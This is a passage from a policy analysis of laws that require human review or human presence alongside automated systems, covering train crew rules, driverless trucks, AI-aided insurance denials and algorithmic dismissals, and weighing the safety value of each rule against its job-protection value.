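| $5.00 | +$1.67 | +$0.83 | +$2.50 |
| $3.00 | −$0.33 | +$0.83 | +$0.50 |
| $0 | −$3.33 | +$0.83 | −$2.50 |

If the review is worth $5.00, the safeguard account justifies it alone, and even someone who doesn't care about the jobs should support it.

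If it is worth nothing, only the jobs account is left. A lawmaker would then have to value a dollar for the reviewers four times as highly as a dollar for the people who pay. If the reviewers could earn only $10 an hour elsewhere, their gain would rise to $2.50 and the ratio would fall to about 1.3, which many people might accept. But the lawmaker would still have to explain why wage insurance or a tax credit wouldn't help the same workers at a lower cost. Collective bargaining is another option, and unions are already negotiating AI-related job protections in their contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

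The $3.00 review is the difficult case because neither account justifies it alone, but the two together do. The reviewers gain $830,000 a year and everyone else loses $330,000. That is a respectable reason for a rule, and a fairly cheap way to help the reviewers. But the net gain becomes a loss if the review is worth less than $2.50, and estimates of error rates are seldom precise enough to rule that out. A legislature that relies on both accounts should say so openly, so that a later legislature can check whether both still hold.

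Some benefits, such as a hearing before a family loses its home, have no agreed monetary value. They belong in the safeguard account as written descriptions, with an estimate of how many people would use them. Lawmakers then have to decide whether these benefits are worth the shortfall in the rest of the account.

### How courts have separated the two

American judges have faced a similar problem in disputes over who may sell caskets. Federal courts normally uphold a state business regulation if it is rationally connected to a legitimate aim, and the challenger must rule out every conceivable justification. In the casket cases, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether protecting a trade from competition is itself a legitimate aim.

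Tennessee allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. Qualifying took two years, and former students testified that caskets and urns made up no more than 5 percent of the mortuary school's curriculum. The state argued that the law protected public health and grieving customers. Boggs, writing for the court in *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), rejected both reasons. Families could legally build their own casket or use none at all, so the law did little for health. Legislators could have protected customers from dishonest sellers by applying the state's conduct rules for funeral directors to casket shops, without requiring a licence. The remaining purpose was to protect funeral directors, who typically marked up caskets by 250 to 600 percent. The court held that this was not a legitimate purpose and struck down the restriction.

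Oklahoma had a nearly identical law. To sell caskets online to customers in the state, a company's owners would have had to complete an apprenticeship that included embalming 25 bodies. Tacha's opinion in *Powers v. Harris* (2004) upheld the law on the ground that a state may protect one of its industries from competition within the state unless this violates a specific constitutional provision or federal law. Tacha added that courts may not ask what really motivated legislators, and that people who dislike such laws should vote for different ones. Tacha also argued that a ban on favouritism would endanger the tax breaks states use to attract employers, and perhaps all occupational licensing.

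Judge Tymkovich agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. In the precedents that Tacha cited, the favoured industry's gain had always come with some plausible public benefit. Tymkovich found such a benefit here too, because the state board had used the law against funeral directors who mistreated customers.

In the third case, *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), Benedictine monks in Louisiana won the right to sell plain wooden caskets for $1,500 and $2,000. Higginbotham took a position close to Tymkovich's. He reasoned that protecting an industry is not enough to justify a law, but that a law that does so can stand if it also serves the public, and that evidence can refute a claimed benefit. The Federal Trade Commission had found no evidence that independent casket sellers significantly harmed customers. Funeral directors and embalmers held eight of the nine seats on the board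 that tried to stop the monks.

*Craigmiles* and *St. Joseph Abbey* require a law to provide some real safeguard, while *Powers* accepts a law that only benefits the protected group. None of these decisions requires the benefits to exceed the costs. A review requirement that leads people to catch a few errors would probably survive under all three, even if each correction cost a hundred times what it saved. A law's survival in court is therefore weak evidence that it is justified.

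A recent ruling on car sales shows how easily a restriction can survive a legal challenge. Texas bars carmakers from selling directly to the public. Lucid, which makes electric cars, challenged the ban, and on 4 September 2026 the court that had sided with the monks ruled against the company. Higginbotham's majority opinion in *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston* (2026) followed precedents that let states stop carmakers from controlling retail sales and abusing that power, but he also wrote separately to express doubts about the result. States passed such bans to protect independent dealers from the manufacturers that supplied them, and Lucid has no independent dealers to exploit. Chief Judge Elrod had similar doubts. Courts may likewise uphold a review requirement for its original reason long after better software has made that reason obsolete, which is an argument for giving the requirement an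 expiry date.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/958* (2018) requires more of member state governments before they restrict who may enter or practise a regulated profession, meaning one open only to people with specific qualifications. It would probably cover a new law allowing only doctors to review medical software, but not one allowing any employee to do so.

The government must identify the risk and consider whether existing law already deals with it. It must also consider whether it treats similar risks similarly and whether a less restrictive measure would work. If the rule sets a minimum number of qualified staff, the government must assess how that minimum interacts with its other restrictions. It bears the burden of proof, and it must keep checking after adoption that the rule remains proportionate.

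Under the directive, "purely economic" grounds can't justify a restriction, but social policy and the protection of workers can. The text doesn't specify whether protecting workers includes protecting their jobs from machines. A government arguing that it does would have to show that the restriction suited its aim and went no further than necessary, and critics could point to wage insurance as a less restrictive alternative. These tests are close to the questions that the two accounts raise, but nobody yet knows how well the directive works in practice, and the European Commission (2024) considered it too early for a full evaluation.

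### Keeping people able to check machines

One argument for protecting jobs is also partly an argument for safeguards. If software takes over a whole occupation, there may eventually be nobody left who can spot its mistakes or do the work when it breaks down. Keeping reviewers employed would then also protect future patients or claimants.

This argument could be made for almost any job, so it needs evidence. Its supporters should first show that people will still be needed, for instance by citing errors that only people caught or breakdowns in which staff took over. They should also show that skill fades without practice and that the required work would preserve it. The colonoscopy studies disagree on whether skill fades.

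Finally, they should show that cheaper practice wouldn't be enough. Suppose the company with a million decisions needs ten people who can decide cases unaided, and each needs four hours of practice a week. That practice would take about 2,000 hours a year and cost $80,000, compared with $3.3 million for reviewing every decision. Only the $80,000 would then belong in the safeguard account, as the cost of keeping the skill. But if newcomers can learn the job only through years of full-time casework, the justified amount could be many times larger.

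A regulator could test whether full-time review makes staff better at correcting errors by randomly assigning some staff to review outputs full time and others to spend a few hours a week deciding cases without the software. A year later, both groups would check the same mixture of right and wrong outputs. If the full-time reviewers corrected more errors without changing more correct outputs to wrong ones, the extra hours could be partly justified as a safeguard. If they did no better, the extra hours would have to be justified by the errors reviewers catch in their current work or by the aim of protecting jobs.

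The European directive suggests a similar order of questions. Governments must consider access to safe, high-quality healthcare when they regulate health professions under it, and a government could argue that this requires doctors who can work without software. But the directive also recognises continuing training as a way to keep professionals up to date, so the government would have to explain why training wasn't enough before it reserved the work for doctors.

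## Train crews and driverless trucks

A 2024 federal rule requires at least two people on most American freight trains, and California legislators have proposed three bills since 2023 to keep a person in driverless trucks or delivery vehicles. Unions backed both efforts, and some cited jobs as well as safety. The argument resembles the one for human review of automated decisions, although the person on board doesn't approve each decision. Someone on the spot is supposed to catch or fix mistakes by a machine or a lone colleague.

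### The two-person rule

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. A system called positive train control (PTC) can now stop a train before it hits another one, takes a curve too fast, enters a work zone or runs through a wrongly set switch. Railroads would like to run some trains with only an engineer.

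The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began considering a minimum crew size after July 2013, when a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The agency proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and at the same time tried to override state laws that required two. California, Washington and Nevada sued, according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size*, and in 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal, ruling that a lack of data could not justify stopping the states from making their own rules. The agency proposed a minimum again in 2022 and adopted it in April 2024.

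The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) describes the rule, which requires two-person crews by default. Smaller railroads may continue one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect, and may start new ones after notifying the agency if those trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the agency's approval for any one-person crew, and smaller railroads need it to begin carrying hazardous materials with one. Railroads seeking approval must submit a risk assessment, and the agency approves the plan if it finds it "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. Smaller railroads that only have to give notice must also fit an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer stops responding.

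Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and on 11 August 2026 the court upheld it by two votes to one. The judges considered whether the agency had stayed within its powers and explained itself reasonably, not whether the rule was wise. The majority called this standard "exceedingly deferential".

### What the evidence on one-person crews showed

Judge Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, accepted four grounds for the rule. Freight trains had grown longer, some to nearly three miles, while the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40 percent from 2013 to 2022. Research had raised concerns about the mental demands on a lone crew member. PTC was new, sometimes failed, and did not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. Railroad workers had also described accidents that a second person had prevented. One former engineer described sounding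 the horn and bell at a young child on the track, without effect, before the conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine and saved the child.

Judge Branch replied in dissent that none of this connected accidents to crew size. In 2016 the agency acknowledged that it lacked "reliable or conclusive statistical data" either way. In 2019 it knew of no accident with a one-person crew that a second person would have prevented, and in 2024 it relied on largely the same research. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The agency's other main example was a collision in North Dakota, where crew members kept an oil fire from spreading, but one train had two people on board and the other had three.

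The rise in human error is weaker evidence than the majority made it sound. Most American trains already had two people on board, including all main-line trains of the largest railroads, so most of the additional accidents probably involved two-person crews. The increase therefore doesn't establish whether one person makes more mistakes than two.

The majority's best answer was that, because disasters are rare, the agency would have to let enough one-person trains crash before it could prove a difference statistically. This is a sound reason for caution, but it would also support adding almost any extra crew member, including a third.

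The Association of American Railroads commissioned a study from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman. According to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, the study found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer than one-person crews, and the head of the FRA cited it when he withdrew the proposal in 2019. Although the industry paid for the study, its finding matches what the agency itself said in 2016. But because one-person trains are few and disasters are rare, a study could easily miss a real difference, so the finding doesn't show that one person is enough.

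Europe has far more experience with one-person crews. A single driver routinely runs freight trains in countries such as Britain and Germany, which is good evidence that one person can do so safely in European conditions. But European freight trains are usually less than half a mile long. If a lone engineer has to inspect the last car of a three-mile train, they have to walk an hour each way and leave nobody at the controls.

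The strongest argument for requiring a conductor is therefore the work needed after something goes wrong, such as setting hand brakes, uncoupling cars to clear a blocked crossing or telling firefighters what the train is carrying. These tasks matter most on long trains with dangerous cargo. The rule partly reflects this because it distinguishes railroads by size and trains by cargo, though not by length.

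### Whether the agency had to count the wages

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate included alerters, risk assessments and administration, but not wages for second crew members. The agency reasoned that railroads already using two-person crews would have no new costs, and that those wanting to use one person could apply for approval.

Branch would have struck down the rule for this omission alone. A railroad that would have switched to one-person crews must keep paying the second person, at least until the agency approves a change. The agency's lawyer told the court that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

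The majority reasoned that the Supreme Court had required a regulator to consider costs in an earlier case because the statute used the phrase "appropriate and necessary", while the railroad statute uses only "necessary". It also found that the railroads had supplied no usable estimate for the final rule. When the agency did count second crew members' wages in 2016, they came to a net $2 million over ten years, out of a total of up to $27.7 million.

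Branch is right about the economics, even if the majority is right about the law. A conductor's pay counts as a cost of the safeguard, just as reviewers' wages do, when the railroad would otherwise have cut the job. If the railroad would have kept the conductor anyway, the rule costs nothing and protects no job.

The agency's total of $6.6 million over ten years would pay for fewer than ten conductors if each cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure). Suppose the rule keeps 1,000 conductors on trains, at $100 million a year. The US Department of Transportation's recent guidance values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so these conductors would have to prevent about eight deaths a year to cover their pay, or one disaster the size of Lac-Mégantic every six years. The number would be lower if they also prevented injuries, fires and evacuations. It would also fall, to about six deaths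 a year, if the conductors could earn only three-quarters as much elsewhere, because their gain would offset a quarter of the cost. Nobody has the data to say whether second crew members prevent that many deaths.

No one knows how many jobs the rule protects either, because railroads and unions also bargain over crew size. Where a union contract already requires a conductor, the rule adds protection only if the railroad could otherwise negotiate an end to that requirement.

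### The exemption in use

Under the rule, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) normally decides a petition within 120 days of receiving it. First Coast Railroad, a short line in Florida and Georgia, requested approval on 8 May 2025. The FRA's notice inviting public comment, *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026), appeared eleven months later, on 14 April 2026, with a deadline of 14 May. A railroad that waits that long pays for the second crew member in the meantime, which is the cost the agency left out.

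First Coast's plan would keep the conductor but move the job out of the cab. The conductor would stay close to the train, within radio range, and still protect road crossings and operate switches. In *FRA Should Reject First Coast Railroad’s Petition for One Person Train Crew* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of 39 transport unions, asks what the railroad would gain. One possible answer is that a conductor in a road vehicle could serve more than one train.

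The unions also object that an alerter can stop a train but can't give first aid or call for help. First Coast said its one-person trains would carry no hazardous materials, but the unions point out that they could collide with trains that do. These are reasonable safety concerns. But Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO's *FRA Should Reject Georgia Central’s Petition for One Person Train Crew* (2026) makes the same objections to another railroad in nearly the same words. Most of these objections, such as fatigue and the risk that the engineer falls ill, apply to every one-person train, so it is hard to see what evidence from a railroad would satisfy the unions.

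A petition of this kind comes close to applying the second separation test in practice, which asks whether someone would drop a rule if the operation were as safe without it. The unions' refusal is consistent with both job protection and a sincere belief that no train is as safe with one person. The engineers' union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), goes further than the rule and wants Congress to permanently require a certified engineer and a certified conductor. It distinguishes "protecting a number" from protecting the professionals who do the work. Certification is evidence of skill, but a permanent law that reserves the second crew position for one occupation would look more like job protection than the present rule does.

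The rule's text looks mainly like a safeguard, because the agency can lift the requirement for a particular operation when the evidence supports it. The practical value of this exemption depends on whether railroads can meet the standard, which the agency raised from "consistent with railroad safety" in the proposal to "as safe or safer" in the final rule. Petitions from small railroads that carry no hazardous materials should be easy to approve, so if even these fail, few railroads will be able to use the exemption.

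Full automation would need separate permission. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* explains that the agency wrote its safety regulations assuming a person operates the train, and that a railroad whose technology doesn't comply can petition the agency. In *Program Approval*, for example, the agency allowed Georgia Central and a sister railroad to test self-propelled battery rail vehicles.

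### California's bills and the governor's vetoes

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed driverless cars on public roads since 2018, but until 2026 it barred driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. As the DMV began to consider lifting that ban, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 316, which would have required a human safety operator in every vehicle of this kind. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2023, calling it unnecessary because the DMV already had the power to regulate driverless trucks.

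Newsom vetoed AB 2286, a nearly identical bill, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025), an analysis of the third bill, reproduces his veto message. Newsom noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy driverless vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them. He rejected the idea that the state had to choose between protecting workers and encouraging technology. He said his office had offered amendments that the bill's supporters did not accept. The message doesn't describe the amendments, so we can infer little from the refusal about what the supporters most wanted.

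The third bill, AB 33, would require a human operator in any autonomous vehicle, light or heavy, that delivers goods directly to a home, or to a business for its own use or for retail sale. Each violation could cost up to $25,000. The state's labour federation, which sponsored the bill with the Teamsters, said its purpose was "To ensure job protection and consumer safety". Aguiar-Curry also mentioned both the danger to the public and the risk to up to 3 million transport jobs.

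AB 33 seems more concerned with protecting jobs than the earlier bills were. AB 316 and AB 2286 applied to heavy vehicles, which do more damage in a crash. AB 33 would also cover a small delivery vehicle made by Nuro, which travels at 25 miles an hour and has no place for a human operator, so requiring one would amount to banning the vehicle. Yet driverless taxis could still carry passengers. The Assembly Committee on Transportation asked whether it made sense to prohibit driverless delivery of goods while allowing it for "far more precious cargo, a human".

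AB 33 would also require the DMV to report, by 2031 or five years after testing starts, on how driverless deliveries affect safety and employment, and to recommend whether to keep the human operator. A finding that the vehicles were safer without an operator would therefore not be enough to decide whether to keep one. The bill is at least open about its two motives, because legislators would see evidence on both.

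### Permits in stages

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV allowed heavy driverless trucks under a series of permits. A manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to operate commercially, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each test phase requires 500,000 miles for heavy trucks and 50,000 for lighter vehicles. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle, its software and the way the company runs it are safe.

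The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that only 100,000 of the miles in each phase have to be in California. Heavy driverless trucks may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads. They must generally stay off roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, except on direct routes between places such as warehouses and freight terminals.

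Before 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke the rules. It can now also shrink a fleet, restrict where or when it operates, or require a person on board again. The DMV can thus add or remove the requirement for a human as evidence arrives.

### What the crash data can show

Companies reported 927 crashes of autonomous vehicles to the federal government in the year before June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. Since reporting began in 2021, they have reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused, and calculating a crash rate from them would require the number of miles driven.

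The best comparison of crash rates comes from Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

This is strong evidence that software can drive a car more safely than people do on the city streets where Waymo operates, but it is much weaker evidence about trucks. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about twenty times as much as a car. It takes far longer to stop and spends most of its time at highway speed. Some advantages should carry over, since software doesn't get drunk or fall asleep. But a truck has to detect a stopped car much farther ahead, and a mistake at 65 miles an hour is more likely to kill someone.

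California's test miles won't settle the question either. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. A truck ten times as deadly would still have a 95 percent chance of completing 500,000 miles without killing anyone. Injuries are more informative because human drivers injure about 77 people per 100 million miles, so a truck with ten times that rate would injure about four people during the same test. Regulators need more frequent events to detect smaller differences. The new rules require companies to report system failures, vehicles stranded in traffic and total miles driven, along with hard braking during tests.

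### What a person in the cab could do

In 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its software shutting down. A truck going 65 miles an hour would cover nearly 240 feet in that time. A supervisor who was watching the road might steer or brake soon enough, but one whose attention had drifted after hours of uneventful driving probably wouldn't.

People can help more when they have minutes to act. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Someone inside would have had a chance to keep it from moving again. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in the same city in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. A driver in each car could have driven on. Emergency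 dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Remote staff can do some of this for many vehicles at once. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. But a remote assistant can't put out warning triangles or pull someone from under a truck, and a single event can strand many vehicles at the same time, as the power cut did. The case for conductors is similar, because they too are most clearly useful after a train has stopped.

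### Cost and jobs on the road

If a person in the cab costs $1 a mile, another invented figure, supervision costs $100 million over 100 million miles. To justify that at $13 million per death, it would have to prevent about eight deaths. Average drivers have about one fatal accident over that distance. Counting injuries and damage would lower the threshold, but even a perfect supervisor would be worth the cost only if the truck alone were considerably more dangerous than a human driver. Such a truck shouldn't be in commercial service. A full-time supervisor is therefore easiest to justify during testing, when nobody yet knows how dangerous the truck is.

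A fixed requirement would protect one job per truck while it lasted. A driver who could earn three-quarters as much elsewhere would gain 25 cents a mile from the requirement, and safety benefits would have to cover the other 75 cents of its cost. The labour federation counts more than half a million people who drive for a living in California. If many of them lost work at once, the gain per mile would be larger.

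Staged permits give drivers a little time, because manufacturers can complete 800,000 of the million test miles in other states. The remote jobs that replace driving may also go abroad. The DMV told the committee that it accepts foreign driving licences for remote staff, so companies can employ them outside the United States.

### Three designs compared

| | Train crew rule | AB 33 | California's 2026 permits |
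|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be on board | Two people, unless an exception applies | One person in every autonomous delivery vehicle | One person in the first test phase |
| What ends the requirement | For the largest railroads, a finding that one person is as safe | A new law | Test miles, a safety case and a permit |
| Who gathers the evidence | The railroad | The DMV, for a report to legislators | The manufacturer |
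| What happens to jobs | They last where approval is hard to get | They last until repeal | Test drivers give way to remote staff |

AB 33 would be hard for companies to evade because an inspector can see whether someone is in the vehicle. But it would still require that person after the safety reason had gone, and the state would learn little about how the vehicles perform without one.

The train rule lets railroads use evidence to get an exemption, but makes that evidence hard to obtain. A large railroad can't collect accident data on three-mile trains with one-person crews until the agency lets it run some. Until then, it has to rely on a risk assessment or on the records of small railroads, whose trains are shorter and slower. If the agency demands more than that, a large railroad would need an exemption to collect the evidence required to get one.

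Staged permits avoid this problem because each phase produces evidence for the next. But a manufacturer could complete the required miles on easy roads, and the regulator could mistake them for proof of safety. Restrictions on cargo and routes would then limit the harm, provided the DMV uses its new powers when the reports show trouble.

The FRA could use stages for trains too. A railroad could keep both people on board for a year while the conductor recorded every error caught and every task the engineer could not have done alone. It could then run a limited number of trains on the same line with one person on board and a conductor nearby, and compare how long each kind of crew took to handle breakdowns and blocked crossings. Those events are common enough to measure within a year or two, whereas another disaster like Lac-Mégantic may not happen for decades.

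## Insurance denials and dismissals by algorithm

American health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for, and employers use it to help decide whom to discipline or dismiss. Several states now require a person to take part when such a decision goes against the patient or the employee.

### What the insurance laws require

Many treatments need prior authorization, meaning the insurer must agree to cover them before the patient receives them. The new laws concern requests that insurers refuse because they judge the treatment medically unnecessary.

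| Law | What software may not do | Who must decide a refusal | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | Deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed clinician competent in the medical issue | Regulators can inspect the software |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | Make a refusal "wholly or partly" | The new section doesn't specify | The insurance commissioner can audit its use at any time |
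| Washington SB 5395 (2026) | Be the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional | Insurers must report the share of denials that AI aided |

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) requires the clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) has almost the same requirements and expressly allows algorithms to approve requests. Neither law stops a clinician from reading the software's recommendation first, and neither sets a minimum time for the review.

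Texas may be stricter, depending on what "partly" means. If a doctor follows a program's recommendation to refuse, the program has arguably made part of the decision. But the Texas Legislature dropped language from an earlier draft that would have barred software from suggesting a refusal or assisting with one "in any way", so an insurer could argue that recommendations are legal. A 2025 Arizona law avoids this problem by regulating the doctor instead of the software. It requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

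These laws cover fewer refusals than their supporters sometimes suggest. States generally can't regulate coverage decisions by Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover about half of older Americans, or by employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. The laws also don't cover refusals for reasons such as missing paperwork or an excluded service. The health research group KFF found that insurers on the federal marketplace cited a lack of medical necessity for only about 6 percent of the in-network claims they denied in 2023.

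### How often refusals are wrong

Wrongly denying an insurance claim can delay cancer treatment or leave a family with a bill it can't pay. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), insurers denied about a quarter of all claims in California in 2024. That figure doesn't show how many denials were mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from appeals. KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 percent of the denials appealed. On the federal marketplace, patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims, and insurers reversed 44 percent of the denials appealed.

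As in *Mathews*, reversals on appeal are a poor guide to the error rate. In Medicare Advantage, reversals make up 82 percent of appealed denials but only 9.6 percent of all denials. Some reversals also result from documents the insurer didn't have when it first decided.

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a more reliable estimate, based on a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had made in one week of 2019. Of the refused requests, 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules, though with a sample of that size the true rate could easily be four percentage points higher or lower. None of these figures separates refusals that software recommended from those that people decided on without it, so nobody outside the insurers knows whether software makes more mistakes.

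Washington's new reports will help a little. Insurers must report the share of denials made with the help of AI and list the ten treatments in each category whose denials they most often reverse on appeal. They don't have to report how long reviewers spend on a case or how often reviewers disagree with the software.

### What the insurers' doctors did

A clinician can check most of these refusals against the medical record and the insurer's written criteria, and can call the treating doctor with questions. However, the reviewer may not take these steps.

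ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged tests and procedures that were not on Cigna's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Patients could still be billed for the refused treatment, but Cigna replied that the program did simple sorting and that nobody went without care because it applied only after treatment.

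Well before SB 1120, California law allowed only licensed clinicians to refuse coverage on grounds of medical necessity. Licensed doctors signed the denials at Cigna, so a law that only restricts who can sign would not have helped. SB 1120 is an improvement because it also lists what the clinician must consider. A regulator who found an average review time of 1.2 seconds would have good evidence that nobody had considered a patient's history.

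A reviewer can also have enough time but little freedom to depart from the algorithm's prediction. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

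Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the tool has a 90 percent error rate, but they base this on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and they say only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of their seven claims because Medicare law overrides them. The judge allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith, because UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the tool is accurate.

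### Why refusals and not approvals

The laws let software approve a request without human review because a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval. The review formula shows how much this difference in harm matters. In the table, the 13 percent figure comes from the inspector general's sample, and the other figures are invented.

| | Reviewing a refusal | Reviewing an approval |
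|---|---|---|
| Software's decision is wrong | 13% | 3% |
| Loss from a wrong decision that stands | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects | 50% | 50% |
| Right decisions that the reviewer spoils | 1% | 1% |
| Loss from a spoiled decision | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of a ten-minute review | $25 | $25 |
| Net result per case | +$282.60 | −$43.50 |

Having a clinician review the algorithm's denials is worth the cost even if the clinician catches only 7 percent of the wrong ones. Reviewing approvals costs more than it saves, partly because a clinician who wrongly overturns an approval deprives a patient of care.

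The case for leaving approvals alone depends on wrong approvals being rare, as well as on each one causing a smaller loss than a wrong denial. If 13 percent of approvals were also wrong, reviewing them would still gain about $60 a case.

The case for requiring human review also depends on who pays for mistakes. Like a bank that approves a bad loan, an insurer that wrongly approves a claim bears the cost itself, at least until it can raise premiums. Correcting a wrong denial means paying for the treatment, so the insurer has a financial reason not to look for wrong denials unless a law requires it to.

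A doctor has also already examined the patient and asked for the treatment, so an approval has had one human check. That check is imperfect because the doctor may profit from the treatment. Unnecessary surgery can injure a patient, and unnecessary spending raises premiums. An insurer could reasonably have a clinician review risky or very expensive procedures before approving them, and all three laws allow this.

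Making refusals more expensive than approvals will probably lead insurers to approve more borderline requests. That helps if they now refuse too many, as the inspector general's sample suggests for Medicare Advantage, but it would do harm if they started approving too many.

### Reasons and appeals

Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored the Washington law, argues that only physicians should be able to deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm" (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). Her reason doesn't depend on error rates. But Cigna's doctors had professional duties too, and an oath does little for patients if the doctor never opens their files.

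Requiring insurers to explain refusals does more for accountability. In California, an insurer must give the clinical reasons in writing and tell the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. In Washington, the notice must state that professional's credentials and specialty, so the treating doctor can see whether they specialize in the relevant field.

Washington patients can also appeal to independent medical reviewers, who may override an insurer's unreasonable criteria. When patients appeal a decision to end care they are already receiving, the insurer must continue it during this review if they ask, but they may have to pay for it if they lose. That risk could deter people with little money from appealing, which strengthens the case for a careful review before an insurer refuses care.

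### What SB 947 requires of employers

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision.

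The law is weak on what counts as corroboration. The reviewer must use the data that went into the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", which "may include" supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to review such material. That is sensible advice, but the law doesn't require it.

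Suppose a broken warehouse scanner wrongly records that an employee was idle for 40 minutes. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find 40 idle minutes and can report that the data support the decision, while one who asks the supervisor will learn that the scanner was broken. Both reviews appear to comply with the law. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

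When the employer announces the decision, it must also give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. It must also name someone to contact and explain that the employee may request a description of their own data that the system used. The employer doesn't have to disclose what evidence the reviewer found, hear from the employee before deciding, or offer an appeal.

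SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", so employers will be tempted to describe the software as one factor among several. The law partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that it used such a system to make the decision. The employer must then prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring a case, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation, although they can also seek damages. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue.

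### The veto of SB 7

SB 947 is the second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), which analyzes the June version of the bill, quotes his veto message. Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought SB 7 restricted useful tools too broadly, for example by barring employers from using customer ratings as the main input.

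| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before using a system | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| What the reviewer must do | Review the output, and compile and review other information | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate with the system's own data or other information |
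| Decisions that need review | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | The same | Discipline and dismissal |

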